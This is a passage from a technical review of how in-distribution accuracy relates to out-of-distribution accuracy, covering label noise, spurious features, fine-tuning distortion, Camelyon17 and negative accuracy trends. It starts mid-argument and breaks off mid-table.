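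A shift that is the same for all models would reduce accuracy much less, unless it happened to match their weights. Suppose the nuisance features in the example above still move by 0.25, but with signs drawn at random in advance. The second classifier's score then typically changes by 0.2 instead of 2. If a change of that size goes against the classifier, its OOD accuracy is still 98%. The corresponding change leaves the first classifier at 96%, so the trend between the two is positive again.

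An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that C2 is more restrictive than they contend. They consider it mild because a shift is unlikely to be exactly perpendicular to the weights and a slight misalignment is enough. But when they varied the angle between the mean shift and the direction most harmful to the model, the trend was negative at angles below 45° and became more positive as the angle approached 90°. With 299 nuisance features, a random direction is typically only about 3° from 90°. C3 is also harder to satisfy when γ is small, because it requires τγN to exceed the largest score.

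Models can share a vulnerable direction if they memorise the same wrong labels or use the same spurious features. A single shift could then lower the accuracy of all of them. Experiments on images can test whether this happens with real data.

### Coloured digits and satellite images

The first image experiment used a version of Colored MNIST in which networks had to tell digits below 5 from the rest. Colour matched the label for 35% of images in one training domain and 70% in the other, but for only 10% in the OOD test set. Sanyal and colleagues trained small networks, from 16 to 2,048 units wide, until they fitted the training labels. ID and OOD accuracy were positively correlated at label noise rates of 0 and 15%, and negatively correlated at 20% and 25%.

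The second experiment, which is closer to practice, used satellite images of five kinds of site, such as smokestacks and places of worship. In 90% of the training images, the kind of site matched a particular region of the world, which created a spurious correlation. The OOD test images came from later years and did not follow this pairing. Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned about 400 ImageNet-pretrained networks with varying architectures, widths, learning rates and weight decay. The noise rate was 50%. If each corrupted label changes to one of the other four classes at random, the correct label is still four times as common as any single wrong one, so the networks can still learn from the labels.

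| Training labels | Region predicts label | Fits every training label | Relation of ID to OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | yes | yes | negative |
| clean | yes | yes | positive |
| noisy | yes | no | positive, but weaker |
| noisy | no | – | almost no correlation |

These comparisons are the best evidence that interpolation matters, because the same noisy data gave a positive trend among the networks that did not fit every label. But those networks were also trained for less time, had stronger regularisation or were narrower, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of interpolation from that of these choices.

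In the last row, noise without a spurious correlation removed the positive trend on the satellite images but did not make it negative. This limits the general claim by Sanyal and colleagues that noisy data and nuisance features can be enough to make the trend negative. The spurious correlation may supply the alignment that C2 needs, since all the networks learn to use regional cues in the same direction and those cues are unreliable in the test set.

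### Noise that strengthens a spurious feature

Label noise can also change which features a model prefers. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, compare two linear classifiers that both fit noisy training data. One uses the core features and memorises the examples whose labels they get wrong. The other does the same with a spurious feature that agrees with the true label with probability p. The core classifier has to memorise a share η of the examples, and the spurious classifier a share (1 − p)(1 − η) + pη. The difference is

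(1 − p)(1 − 2η).

With 1,000 examples and p = 0.9, the spurious classifier has to memorise 100 more examples than the core classifier when the labels are clean. At a noise rate of 25%, it has to memorise 300 and the core classifier 250, a difference of 50. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights. Qiao and Low prove that the spurious classifier has smaller weights if the weight it saves on the features themselves (the core features usually need larger weights) exceeds the weight it needs for the extra memorisation. Noise reduces the weight needed for that memorisation, so it favours the spurious feature.

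The theorem implies that more data should instead help the core features, because the extra penalty is proportional to the number of examples. In Qiao and Low's simulation, more data did reduce all test errors despite the noise. The simulation by Sanyal and colleagues used another kind of shift, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they show that larger noisy datasets aren't always harmful.

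Adding noise also increased error on the majority group, but much less than on the minority, so accuracy on both groups fell as noise increased. On real benchmarks, algorithms that resist label noise did no better overall than ordinary training. Qiao and Low suspect that models rely less on spurious features in those benchmarks.

Memorisation can favour a spurious feature even when every label is right. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study examples with a core feature, an easily learned spurious feature, and noise features specific to each example. The spurious feature agrees with the label for 90% of training examples. Without the noise features, a classifier first learns the spurious feature and then has to learn the core feature to get the other 10% right. With them, it can memorise those 10% instead of learning the core feature. Bayat and colleagues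 prove that, in the limit of large datasets and under conditions on the size of these features, the classifier's predictions for new examples follow the spurious feature.

This classifier has 90% accuracy on fresh ID examples and 50% on a test set where the spurious feature is uninformative. The classifier that learned the core feature has 100% on both. Memorisation lowered both accuracies, so a line through the two models slopes upward. The result explains poor OOD accuracy but not a negative trend.

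A negative trend can arise without memorisation if label noise makes the core feature a worse predictor than the spurious one. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) reports this change in text classification. As the noise rate rose, standard training relied more on the spurious feature and failed badly when the test data reversed its correlation with the label. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features whose relation to the label is stable across training environments, was largely unaffected.

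The same thing may have happened with the coloured digits. Sanyal and colleagues describe corrupting the labels before assigning the colours, which suggests that colour followed the corrupted label. Colour would then help a network predict wrong labels as well as right ones, while the digit's shape would become less useful as noise increased. The satellite experiment is better evidence for memorisation because its negative trend disappeared among networks that did not interpolate.

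### How realistic are the noise rates?

Few datasets have half their labels wrong. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) cites an estimate of roughly 5% for real-world datasets. Rates are higher when ordinary crowd workers label images without much checking. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) measured about 18% on CIFAR-10 and 40.2% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The rate was about 5% in a more strictly controlled relabelling of CIFAR-10. Label noise of 20%, the level at which the trend turned negative on coloured digits, is therefore plausible for carelessly labelled data. The satellite experiment used 50%, which is above all of these figures, and nobody seems to have measured whether its trend stays negative at 5 or 10%.

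Human labelling errors also differ from random flips. In *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, Paleka and Sanyal (2022) proved that any classifier that fits enough randomly mislabelled data is vulnerable to adversarial examples, because most inputs end up close to a mislabelled one. The theorem requires more training examples than any ordinary image dataset could provide, but experiments show the effect with far fewer. They also found that human errors did less harm than random errors at the same rate. This result is about adversarial attacks, but if human errors are easier to fit with meaningful features, fitting them should also require less memorisation with nuisance features.

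Noise that affects only minority groups could be worse than random flips. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests such noise at rates of up to 60%. Suppose a spurious feature agrees with the true label for 90% of examples, and 60% of the labels in the remaining 10% are flipped. With two classes, each flip makes the label agree with the spurious feature. The spurious feature then matches 96% of the training labels and the core feature 94%, although only 6% of all labels are wrong. A classifier can therefore fit these labels better by using the spurious feature than by using the core feature, even if it memorises nothing.

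Interpolation is common. Large networks can fit noisy training labels completely, and theory shows this needn't ruin ID accuracy. Most of that theory covers only ID performance. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) gives bounds for a shifted distribution, but they are for linear regression and don't cover accuracy. Developers can avoid interpolation by stopping training early or regularising more strongly. The satellite networks trained this way still showed a positive trend.

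Independent tests of the negative trend are hard to find. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) cites the finding as a reason to develop methods for noisy data under distribution shift. A convincing replication would use human labelling errors, test all models on the same shift, and vary training set size separately from regularisation and training time.

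## Why do pretrained and fine-tuned models leave the trend?

The theories so far mostly describe models that learn only from the task's training data. Many classifiers are instead pretrained, meaning that the network first learns general features from a larger, separate dataset. Developers then usually fine-tune the network by training all its weights further on the task's data. They can also train only its last layer (linear probing) or use it zero-shot, without any training on the task. ID accuracy still refers to the distribution of the task's training data, even when the model has learned from other data.

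### Pretrained models on and off the line

In 2021, Miller and colleagues found that pretraining moves models off the line for some tasks but not for others. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 were more accurate on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but they stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. The same was true for satellite images. On the wildlife photographs, fine-tuned networks fell on a separate line.

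Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows objects from more angles than the wildlife training set does, which would help with photographs from new cameras. It would help less with satellite images, which are always taken from directly above. They did not test this idea. The fine-tuned wildlife models also seemed to lie higher relative to the trend when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though the most accurate models on both distributions were trained without it.

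Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 without training them on CIFAR-10, and allowed only answers that matched one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. These zero-shot models fell on a different line from the models trained on CIFAR-10, closer to the diagonal but still below it. Since training had given them no advantage on the original test set, their remaining drop in accuracy suggests that the new images are harder for current methods. The smaller size of the drop suggests that training on CIFAR-10 causes part of the usual loss.

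Zero-shot CLIP was slightly above the usual line but below the zero-shot ImageNet classifiers. With only its last layer trained, CLIP was still above the line for CIFAR-10.2 but not clearly off the line for satellite images. Miller and colleagues point out that CLIP's web images probably include far more of the objects in CIFAR-10 than of the sites in the satellite data.

### Extra data in the Gaussian model

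The Gaussian theorem assumes that classifiers are independent of Δ, the direction in which the shift moves the class means. Pretraining data that resemble the shifted data carry information about Δ. The learned weights can therefore point partly along Δ, which raises OOD accuracy above the trend line.

Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 0, 50 or 100 examples from a third distribution to the training set. Its class mean is the shifted mean plus another random vector, and its noise has twice the variance, so the extra examples resemble the shifted data. As they added more, logistic regression became more accurate on the shifted data and less accurate in-distribution. For each number of extra examples, the models fell roughly on a separate line, although the theorem no longer guarantees a line.

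A simpler classifier shows where the gain comes from. Its weight vector is the sum of all training inputs, each multiplied by its label (1 or −1). The figures below are calculated from the simulation's settings, with 100 ID examples and the first 1,000 coordinates of each input.

| Extra examples | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy on the original line | Actual OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
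| 50 | 98.4% | 93.4% | 95.6% |
| 100 | 98.3% | 93.2% | 96.4% |

Each extra example adds a little of Δ to the weights, along with noise and a second direction that helps on neither distribution. The effect depends on the balance between extra and ID examples. With 50 extra examples, the classifier is 0.20 probits above the line when there are 100 ID examples, but would be only 0.004 above it with 10,000.

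On this account, the pretraining data must contain information about the particular shift, however large the dataset is. That fits the difference between CLIP's results on CIFAR-10 and on satellite images. But the account doesn't help much in predicting new cases, because nobody can determine Δ by inspecting the images.

### Robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, measured effective robustness after every pass through the fine-tuning data. Some models were pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, and others were pretrained on JFT, a Google dataset of 300 million images, and fine-tuned on ImageNet. Effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning and then declined, even as ID and OOD accuracy both increased. Networks trained from random weights had no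 significant effective robustness at any stage.

On ImageNetV2, effective robustness vanished by the end of training. The same network kept some of it on artistic renditions and on household objects in unusual settings, so a model can return to the trend line for one shift while staying above the line for another. Effective robustness peaked at a higher level for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets.

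The Gaussian calculation suggests that fine-tuning on ID data may gradually override what the model learned about the shift. If so, mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning should help preserve effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. Ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing in ImageNet images kept that accuracy at 63% but preserved no more effective robustness than ordinary fine-tuning. Retaining accuracy on the pretraining task is therefore not enough to keep a model above the line, which is evidence against the simplest version of the Gaussian explanation.

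### Errors that earlier models don't make

Mania and Sra gave two possible reasons why a new model would leave the line in their theory. Adding the model might show that the two distributions are not close, because it is right on groups of examples that become much more common under the shift. Or the distributions might remain close while the new model makes different errors from earlier models, which they guessed was the case for CLIP.

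Andreassen and colleagues tested the guess on ImageNet by measuring dominance probability, which is how often the less accurate of two models is right where the more accurate one is wrong. These probabilities were higher for zero-shot CLIP, and for a JFT model at its peak effective robustness, than for any pair of ordinary ImageNet models. The distributions still met the closeness condition. The ordinary models all misclassified the same 4.8% of the images, but the JFT model got about 10% of these right and CLIP about 8%.

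These results support Mania and Sra's guess and also show a limit of the single-skill account, since some images that are hard for ordinary models are easier for these two. But a model can make different errors from ordinary models without being above the line. After CLIP's last layer was trained on ImageNet, its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was close to zero, although its dominance probabilities were still unusually high.

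CLIP's use of language may not be the main reason for its effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on JFT zero-shot, by matching JFT's classes to ImageNet's. This classifier had about the same effective robustness as CLIP, though its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points lower.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

Fine-tuning can also lower OOD accuracy outright, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed in theory and experiments. Their theory concerns regression with a two-layer linear model,

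prediction = vᵀBx.

The matrix B turns an input x with d coordinates into k features, and the vector v, called the head, combines the features into a prediction. The true labels are given by the same formula with ideal values B\* and v\*. Pretraining supplies a matrix B₀ close to B\*. Linear probing keeps B₀ fixed and trains only v, while fine-tuning trains both B and v by gradient descent with very small steps.

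For a training example (x, y), a gradient step changes B by a multiple of

(y − vᵀBx) · v xᵀ.

If a direction u is perpendicular to every training input x, then xᵀu = 0 and the step leaves Bu unchanged. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only along directions that occur in the training data. But the head applies to all directions, so a head that suits the changed features may be wrong for the unchanged ones.

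A two-dimensional example shows the damage. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and pretraining has found them exactly, so B₀ = (0.6, 0.8) and the ideal head v is 1. All training inputs lie along the first axis. If gradient descent takes very small steps, v² minus the square of the first feature weight stays constant during training, which determines the final values.

| Starting head | Final head | Final feature weights | Prediction for (1, 0), true value 0.6 | Prediction for (0, 1), true value 0.8 |
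|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | (0.90, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 1.93 | (0.31, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

All three models fit the training data perfectly. When the head starts at zero, training increases the first feature weight as well as the head, so the head stops short of 1. The model in the last row starts with the head that linear probing would find, so there is no error to correct and its weights don't change.

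Theorem 3.3 gives a lower bound on OOD error that holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

√(OOD error) ≥ √s · [(c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖)/(1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε].

Here ε is the error in the pretrained features, w\* is the vector of true weights, and s is the mean square of the OOD inputs in the direction where they vary least. The number c measures how much the features use directions missing from the training data. The term φ² = |(v₀ᵀv\*)² − (v\*ᵀv\*)²| depends on the starting head v₀ and is zero if the head starts at its ideal value.

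The proof uses the link between the head and the features. To be accurate in the directions missing from the training data, the head has to approach v\*. If it started far from v\*, the features must have changed a lot by then, which causes errors in the directions the training data cover. Stopping early therefore can't remove the problem.

In the example with a starting head of zero and s = 1, the bound is 0.20 and the actual value after training is 0.27. The bound is much weaker with many features. With k = 100, true weights of length 1 and a starting head of zero, the first term is at most 0.025, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless ε is below 0.025.

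Kumar and colleagues also prove that, as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the ratio of linear probing's OOD error to fine-tuning's approaches zero. In-distribution, fine-tuning has lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can correct them and linear probing can't. The trade-off therefore requires features that are good but not perfect. These results compare the squared error of two training methods, so they don't establish a negative trend in accuracy across a collection of models.

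### Fine-tuning against training only the last layer

Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten distribution shifts, using networks pretrained with CLIP or MoCo, a method that learns from unlabelled images. All figures are accuracies in percent.

| Task and shift | Fine-tuning, ID | Last layer only, ID | Fine-tuning, OOD | Last layer only, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1 | 97.3 | 91.8 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
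| CIFAR-10 to STL-10, another image source | 97.3 | 91.8 | 82.4 | 85.1 |
| Living-17, new kinds of each animal | 97.1 | 96.5 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| Entity-30, new kinds of each object | 93.6 | 90.6 | 60.7 | 63.2 |
| Satellite images, North America to Africa and Europe | 56.5 | 49.1 | 32.0 | 36.6 |
| DomainNet, sketches to other styles | 84.5 | 89.4 | 55.5 | 79.7 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 81.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.7 |
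| ImageNet to artistic renditions | 81.7 | 79.7 | 52.4 | 70.6 |
| ImageNet to sketches | 81.7 | 79.7 | 40.5 | 46.4 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-A | 81.7 | 79.7 | 27.8 | 45.7 |

On average, fine-tuning was 2 points more accurate in-distribution and 7 points less accurate out-of-distribution. The average out-of-distribution gap would be 5 points without DomainNet, which doesn't show a trade-off because fine-tuning did worse there on both distributions.

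Fine-tuning beat linear probing on the two reproduced test sets, as the theory would suggest for small shifts. Both methods also fall almost on the ordinary trend line there. The line that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 92.5% for fine-tuning and 82.3% for linear probing, within half a point of both results. Linear probing does better when the same two models are tested on STL-10.

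Several results support the distortion theory. Even when Kumar and colleagues used OOD test accuracy to choose the stopping point and learning rate, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% OOD, compared with 67.1% for linear probing. With a worse pretrained network, fine-tuning had higher OOD accuracy than linear probing on Living-17, 71% to 66%. Training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network gave the best averages, 85.7% in-distribution and 68.9% OOD.

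The direct measurement of distortion is less convincing. On Living-17, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved farther, as the theory predicts, but the OOD features moved almost as far, whereas in the theory features in the missing directions don't move at all.

Distortion also can't explain every loss of effective robustness. Andreassen and colleagues saw effective robustness rise and fall in the same way when they trained only the last layer, which leaves the features unchanged.

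Later evidence conflicts with the ranking. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning strategies across six training domains, including infographics and quick drawings. Linear probing had the lowest OOD robustness (61%) and full fine-tuning had the highest (73%). The pretrained features may have been poor for some of these domains, which could explain the reversal, since Kumar and colleagues' result depends on good features. Either way, linear probing isn't generally safer under distribution shift.

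### What is in-distribution for a foundation model?

Recent papers on foundation models, which are models pretrained on very broad data, mostly report accuracies rather than distances from a fitted line. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), vision-language models such as CLIP hold 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best reaches 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the best self-supervised model with large-scale pretraining. These scores are not adjusted for ID accuracy, so the models could be on or above the line. *OODBench* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models do much worse on its OOD items. One model's accuracy falls from 87.75% to 47.23% on a task where guessing gives 50%.

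Dünkel and colleagues adjusted for ID accuracy in their tests on generated images. Larger models in the DeiT3 family were more accurate after the shift, but their higher ID accuracy accounted for the gain. With ID accuracy held constant, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36, so greater size alone did not lift these models above the trend.

It is hard to say which test sets are OOD for models trained on web data. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue that the blur, noise and compression artefacts in ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted photographs, are no longer OOD because web datasets already contain such images. They created six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and tested 58 models. Accuracy on ImageNet-C had levelled off, while accuracy on the new images still varied widely.

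Li and colleagues had no exact measure of how far their images were from the training data, so they used three indirect ones. One was model accuracy, which is partly circular, since an image can be hard without being unusual. Another was a distance between image features. By this measure, the new images were about 70 from the web dataset LAION, and ImageNet-C was about 40 from it.

CLIP's robustness raises the same problem. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* attributes CLIP's strong results on artistic renditions largely to such images in its training data. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found overlap between pretraining data and natural-shift test sets, and CLIP's advantage did not carry over to other robustness tests. But *Feature contamination* (2024) cites experiments in which CLIP kept much of its robustness after researchers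 removed training images similar to the test images. Both findings can be right, because removing close matches to particular test sketches may leave many other sketches in the training data, which in the Gaussian model could still carry information about the shift.

Which models appear robust can depend on the choice of ID test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, and reached opposite conclusions depending on which dataset it used to measure ID accuracy.

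Suppose some models are trained on ImageNet and others on YFCC. Each model scores 0.6 probits higher on the dataset it trained on, and its OOD probit is the average of its probits on the two datasets. The YFCC models then lie 0.6 probits above the ImageNet models when OOD accuracy is plotted against ImageNet accuracy, and 0.6 below them when it is plotted against YFCC accuracy. All the models lie on one plane when the two ID accuracies are separate axes, and neither group is more robust than the other.

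The proposed remedy is to measure effective robustness as the deviation from such a plane. It works when researchers can draw a test set from each training distribution, but they can't do that for a model whose developer has not disclosed its training data.

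## Which exceptions were observed, and which did the theories anticipate?

The linear trend also fails among models trained only on the task's own data, without pretraining. Some of these failures are real, but others result from how researchers chose the models or the test examples, and a theory should get no credit for explaining those.

### Tissue images from a new hospital

The clearest failure is on Camelyon17. The task is to classify small patches of lymph-node tissue by whether their centre contains tumour. The training set has 302,436 patches from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. The ID test set has 33,560 other patches from the same slides. The OOD test set has 85,054 patches from ten slides at another hospital, where staining and imaging differ. Half of the patches in each set contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

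Miller and colleagues trained neural networks and random-feature models on this task from scratch. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, OOD accuracy ranged from about 50% to 95%, where 50% is no better than guessing. The R² between ID and OOD accuracy was 0.40.

Random seeds could cause this kind of scatter, since they determine a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. To test this, Miller and colleagues trained each model ten times and averaged its accuracies. If seeds caused all the scatter, averaging would cut the variance around the line to a tenth, raising R² from 0.40 to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.06) ≈ 0.87. The averaged accuracies gave an R² of 0.39.

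| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs | R² expected if seeds caused all the scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| From scratch, stopped by ID validation accuracy | – | 0.77 | – |
| From scratch, stopped by OOD validation accuracy | – | 0.46 | – |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| With colour jitter | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

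The last column is a rough calculation that assumes averaging does not change the slope or the spread of ID accuracies. It suggests that seeds account for little of the scatter in ordinary training but nearly all of the scatter that remains with colour jitter.

Colour jitter, which randomly alters the colours of the training images to imitate the differences between hospitals, also raised average OOD accuracy considerably. Networks trained this way can't rely as much on the exact colour of a stain, so reliance on colour probably causes much of the original scatter. Miller and colleagues caution that the trend might not extend to weaker models, because all of these had fairly high ID accuracy. But a narrow range of ID accuracies normally lowers R², so it can't explain the R² of 0.95.

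The relationship between ID and OOD accuracy also depends on when training stops. Stopping each network according to its accuracy on held-out ID images raised R² from 0.39 to 0.77. Miller and colleagues don't explain the increase, but it may occur because late training changes OOD accuracy while barely changing ID accuracy.

### How many independent test images are there?

Sampling error can matter even in a test set of 85,054 patches, because patches from the same slide resemble each other. A standard correction divides the number of patches by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the number of patches per slide, about 8,505, and c is the correlation between a model's errors on two patches from the same slide.

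With c = 0.1, the OOD test set is equivalent to only about 100 independent images, and an accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 4.3 points instead of 0.15. With c = 0.5, it is equivalent to about 20 images, and the standard error is 9.7 points. Models' errors would have to depend very strongly on the slide for this to spread their accuracies from 50% to 95%. Each architecture would also have to get much the same slides wrong in all ten runs, since averaging would otherwise have removed the scatter.

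Miller and colleagues tested the effect of similar images on a simpler task, telling aeroplanes from cats. They took images of each class from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2 and made altered copies until each test set had 10,000 images. The linear fit was very poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with a hundred or more, and they report a rise in R² from 0.66 to 0.94. Repetition in the training set weakened the fit less, and models trained on copies of just two images per class still gave an R² of 0.89.

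This experiment shows that a large test set with few independent images can produce scatter by itself, but not that this happened with the tissue images. The effect of colour jitter suggests another cause. A test set with slides from many more patients would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

### Corrupted images and wildlife photographs

CIFAR-10-C applies 19 artificial corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images, at five levels of severity. Miller and colleagues found linear trends with an R² of at least 0.94 for eight of them: fog, snow, frost, brightness, saturation, spatter, defocus blur and elastic distortion. Several others had no linear trend, and Gaussian noise was among the worst.

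The eight include weather, colour, blur and geometric distortion, so the visual type of the corruption doesn't separate the regular cases from the irregular ones. All the corruptions were applied to the same original images, and in most cases the models come from the same collection. A shortage of independent images therefore probably didn't cause the irregular plots here, though it might have for the tissue slides.

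In the wildlife data, the trend depends on how researchers define the ID test set. Camera traps take photographs in bursts, so consecutive pictures often show the same animal in the same place. The first version of the benchmark split individual photographs at random between the training set and the ID test set, so the test set contained near-copies of some training images. The second version split the photographs by date. In both versions, the OOD photographs came from other cameras.

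With the random split, the correlation was far weaker. Fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores but widely varying OOD scores, so they formed a nearly vertical line. Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main cause, although the two experiments also differed in image resolution and some training settings. The vertical line is therefore largely an artefact of an ID test on which models can score well by memorising particular scenes.

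Even with the better split, the wildlife results are noisy. They use macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages the species equally. Many species have ten or fewer test photographs, so a few mistakes can change the score noticeably. Among models trained without weight decay, every model's error bars crossed the fitted line except those of one AlexNet. Miller and colleagues consider these error bars somewhat pessimistic, but the R² of 0.536 for models trained from scratch may still reflect measurement error more than real differences in robustness.

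Testing a wider range of models can also reveal failures of the linear trend that would otherwise be missed. Lines fitted only to standard networks predicted the accuracy of simple, very low-accuracy classifiers fairly well on ImageNetV2 and on sketches, but poorly on ObjectNet, which contains household objects in unusual settings.

### Vertical, flat and shapeless plots

In a large study, Wenzel and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on a variety of datasets, using different architectures and kinds of data augmentation. Teney and colleagues describe four typical patterns in the resulting plots and suggest a cause for each.

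| Pattern | Suggested cause |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild |
| Vertical line | Several features give high ID accuracy, but not all of them still work after the shift |
| Horizontal line at low OOD accuracy | The shift is so severe that almost nothing the models learned still works |
| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but the task is harder, so ID accuracy varies too |

The causes are plausible interpretations, not results of controlled experiments. A vertical line can also appear when the ID test set contains near-copies, as with the wildlife photographs, or when the chosen models all have nearly the same ID accuracy.

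Wenzel and colleagues reported no trade-off between in-distribution accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues write that this didn't match their experience, and they looked directly for negative trends.

They started with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the Camelyon17 benchmark's creators had trained from different seeds. They froze each network except for its last layer and retrained that layer for 1 to 10 epochs, or passes through the training data, with ten new seeds. This produced 1,000 classifiers. When they plotted each network separately, ID accuracy rose and OOD accuracy fell with further epochs in nearly every case. The new seeds made little difference.

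The range of ID accuracies in these plots was narrow, so Teney and colleagues also trained classifiers to differ from one another. Their method trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and minimises

classification loss + 10 × alignment.

To measure alignment, they compute the gradient of each copy's strongest output with respect to the features, then sum the dot products of these gradients over every pair of copies. A low total means the copies respond to different features. They chose the weight of 10 because it gave a wide range of ID accuracies.

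Across the varied classifiers, which were trained to disagree with one another, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy, peaked, and then fell. This is strong evidence that the same features support classifiers with higher OOD accuracy and somewhat lower ID accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how often ordinary training leads to a negative trend, because classifiers are not normally trained to disagree. The ordinary classifiers are better evidence of that. They also showed negative trends, but only over a small range.

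### How a choice of models can hide a negative trend

To find out why earlier studies had missed the pattern, Teney and colleagues replotted their own data. They kept only the classifiers trained for the full ten epochs and combined all ten networks in one plot. The negative trends disappeared, and the points formed a vertical line like the one in Wenzel and colleagues' study.

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Between the first and last epoch, one network goes from 97.0% ID and 80% OOD accuracy to 97.4% and 78%. Another goes from 97.0% and 70% to 97.4% and 68%. In both networks, OOD accuracy falls as ID accuracy rises, but a plot of the last epoch alone doesn't show this because both points have the same ID accuracy.

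Choosing each model's settings or stopping point by ID accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. Teney and colleagues criticise Spawrious, a 2023 benchmark, for this. Spawrious tuned every method for ID accuracy, reached 98 to 99% each time, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD accuracy.

Such a narrow range of ID accuracies lowers R², so it could hide a positive trend just as easily.

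Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Teney and colleagues argue that different architectures often learn similar features and have similar weaknesses, so a plot of many models can still cover only a small part of what is possible.

### Negative trends on other data

Teney and colleagues repeated the search on five more datasets, which they say they chose without knowing what patterns to expect. They used standard architectures and well-known training methods, ran each with ten seeds, and plotted every epoch. They report negative patterns, to varying degrees, on four of the five datasets.

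| Dataset and task | OOD measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| WildTime-arXiv, field of a scientific abstract | accuracy in another period | clear trade-off |
| Waterbirds, type of bird | worst-group accuracy | negative trend, both with fine-tuning and with only the last layer trained |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | worst-group accuracy | trade-off with fine-tuning, minimal with only the last layer trained |
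| WildTime-Yearbook, sex of a person in a portrait | average and worst-period accuracy in another period | mostly positive, with a small trade-off at the highest accuracies |
| WildTime-MIMIC, hospital readmission | performance in another period | mostly positive |

These results are less uniform than "four out of five" suggests. On the yearbook portraits, OOD accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy over most of the plot. On waterbirds and CivilComments, the vertical axis shows accuracy in the worst group, which can fall while overall OOD accuracy rises.

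The scientific abstracts are the best example, because the negative pattern there concerns ordinary accuracy. But part of the trade-off may arise because some of the training methods correct for how common each class is, and a correction that suits one period can be wrong for another. That would explain differences between methods better than it explains the trade-off that Teney and colleagues also found across epochs of the same method.

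They found further cases in published results, which the original papers had often not mentioned. On three benchmarks that test whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another, methods with higher ID accuracy did worse on OOD tests designed to defeat shortcuts. For question answering, where the shifts were milder, the same researchers' results showed a positive trend. Another study trained the language model BERT with different random seeds and found that ID accuracy stayed similar while accuracy on a test of such shortcuts varied widely.

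Cases collected in this way can't show how common negative trends are. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency is difficult to estimate.

### Choosing the test images

Researchers can also look for negative trends by selecting test examples instead of models. Such searches produced CIFAR-10-Neg and the subsets that Salaudeen and colleagues found in 2025. A search of this kind finds a negative trend whenever better models do worse on some of the images, so a subset's size is more informative than its existence.

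Odd or mislabelled pictures might make up the small subset of sketches in PACS, but they are unlikely to make up a subset that contains most of the chest X-rays. To test such a subset on new images, researchers would need a rule for telling in advance which images belong to it.

### A score for the remaining variation

If models with equal ID accuracy differ in OOD accuracy, another measurement might predict the difference. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, propose a score that requires no shifted data:

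score = 1 − (average squared difference between outputs for related images)/(average squared difference for random pairs).

For chest X-rays, related images are successive pictures of the same patient. A high score means the model's output changes little between visits compared with how much it differs between patients.

They tested 44 models on X-rays from other sources and measured each model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The table gives the rank correlation of OOD AUROC with their score and with ID AUROC.

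| OOD dataset | New score | ID AUROC |
|---|---|---|
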